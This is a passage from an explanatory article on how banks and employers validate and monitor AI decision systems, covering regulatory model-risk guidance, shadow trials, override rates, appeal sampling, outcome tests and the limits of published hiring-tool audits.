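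The exclusion has limited legal effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law, including breaches of the rules on refusal notices. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance is less specific than what it replaced. According to PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026), it drops the minimum annual review and the detailed expectations for override analysis and testing models against past outcomes. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering checks. In April, the regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

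A bank can reasonably apply the three parts of validation to a chatbot anyway. Since it can't inspect the model's design, it will have to rely more on controlled tests before launch and checks of outcomes afterwards.

### Monitoring the system in use

Before using a new system to make decisions, the deployer can run it alongside the existing process and hide its answers from staff. If the model's and staff's decisions match on 1,840 of 2,000 applications, experts can examine the other 160 without knowing which decision came from the model. They should also check a sample of the 1,840, because the model and staff may make the same mistake. This trial can't show how the model's recommendations will affect reviewers, so the deployer also needs to run a test in which reviewers see them.

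After launch, the override rate can give an early warning. If reviewers normally change 5% of the model's decisions and handle 400 a week, they will make about 20 changes a week, usually varying by chance between 11 and 29. A fall to four could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. The deployer can find out which by planting cases with known answers.

Appeals help identify individual mistakes but give a poor estimate of how many there are. If 200 of 10,000 refused applicants appeal and 60 win, the 30% success rate can't be applied to the other 9,800, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The deployer can estimate the mistakes among those 9,800 by reviewing a random sample of 300. If 12 of the 300 refusals were wrong, then about 390 of the 9,800 probably were too, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 670. The 12 applicants found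 to have been wrongly refused should also get a new decision.

The final test compares the system's predictions with what happened to the people it selected. A lender can compare predicted with actual defaults, and an employer can compare scores with later job performance. To learn something about the people it would normally reject, a lender can approve a small random share of applicants who just miss its cutoff and accept some extra losses. An employer can interview a few randomly chosen candidates whom the model rejected.

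These results arrive slowly. A lender that defines default over a year may have switched to another model long before it learns how well the first one worked. It can watch for missed first payments in the meantime, but it can't wait for defaults before deciding whether a new version is safe, so the tests before launch matter even more.

### What outside auditors can't see

A researcher with a chatbot account can test a model but not an employer's use of it, because they don't know the prompt, the cutoff, the files the model received or how often recruiters disagree with it. Even the published New York audits leave out basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of them or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. Some companies posted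 the new report at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

An independent auditor hired by the company can see more, but only what the company or its supplier provides. The company also pays the auditor. One auditor in the study stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The most candid results may never become public. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which also covered Workday's bias-testing data.

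Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public archive, in a standard format and with the tool's version number. That would make audits easier to compare, but outsiders still couldn't check them against the original files. A regulator could if it had the power to demand the frozen configuration and run its own cases through it. New York's department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which would let it see more than a published summary.
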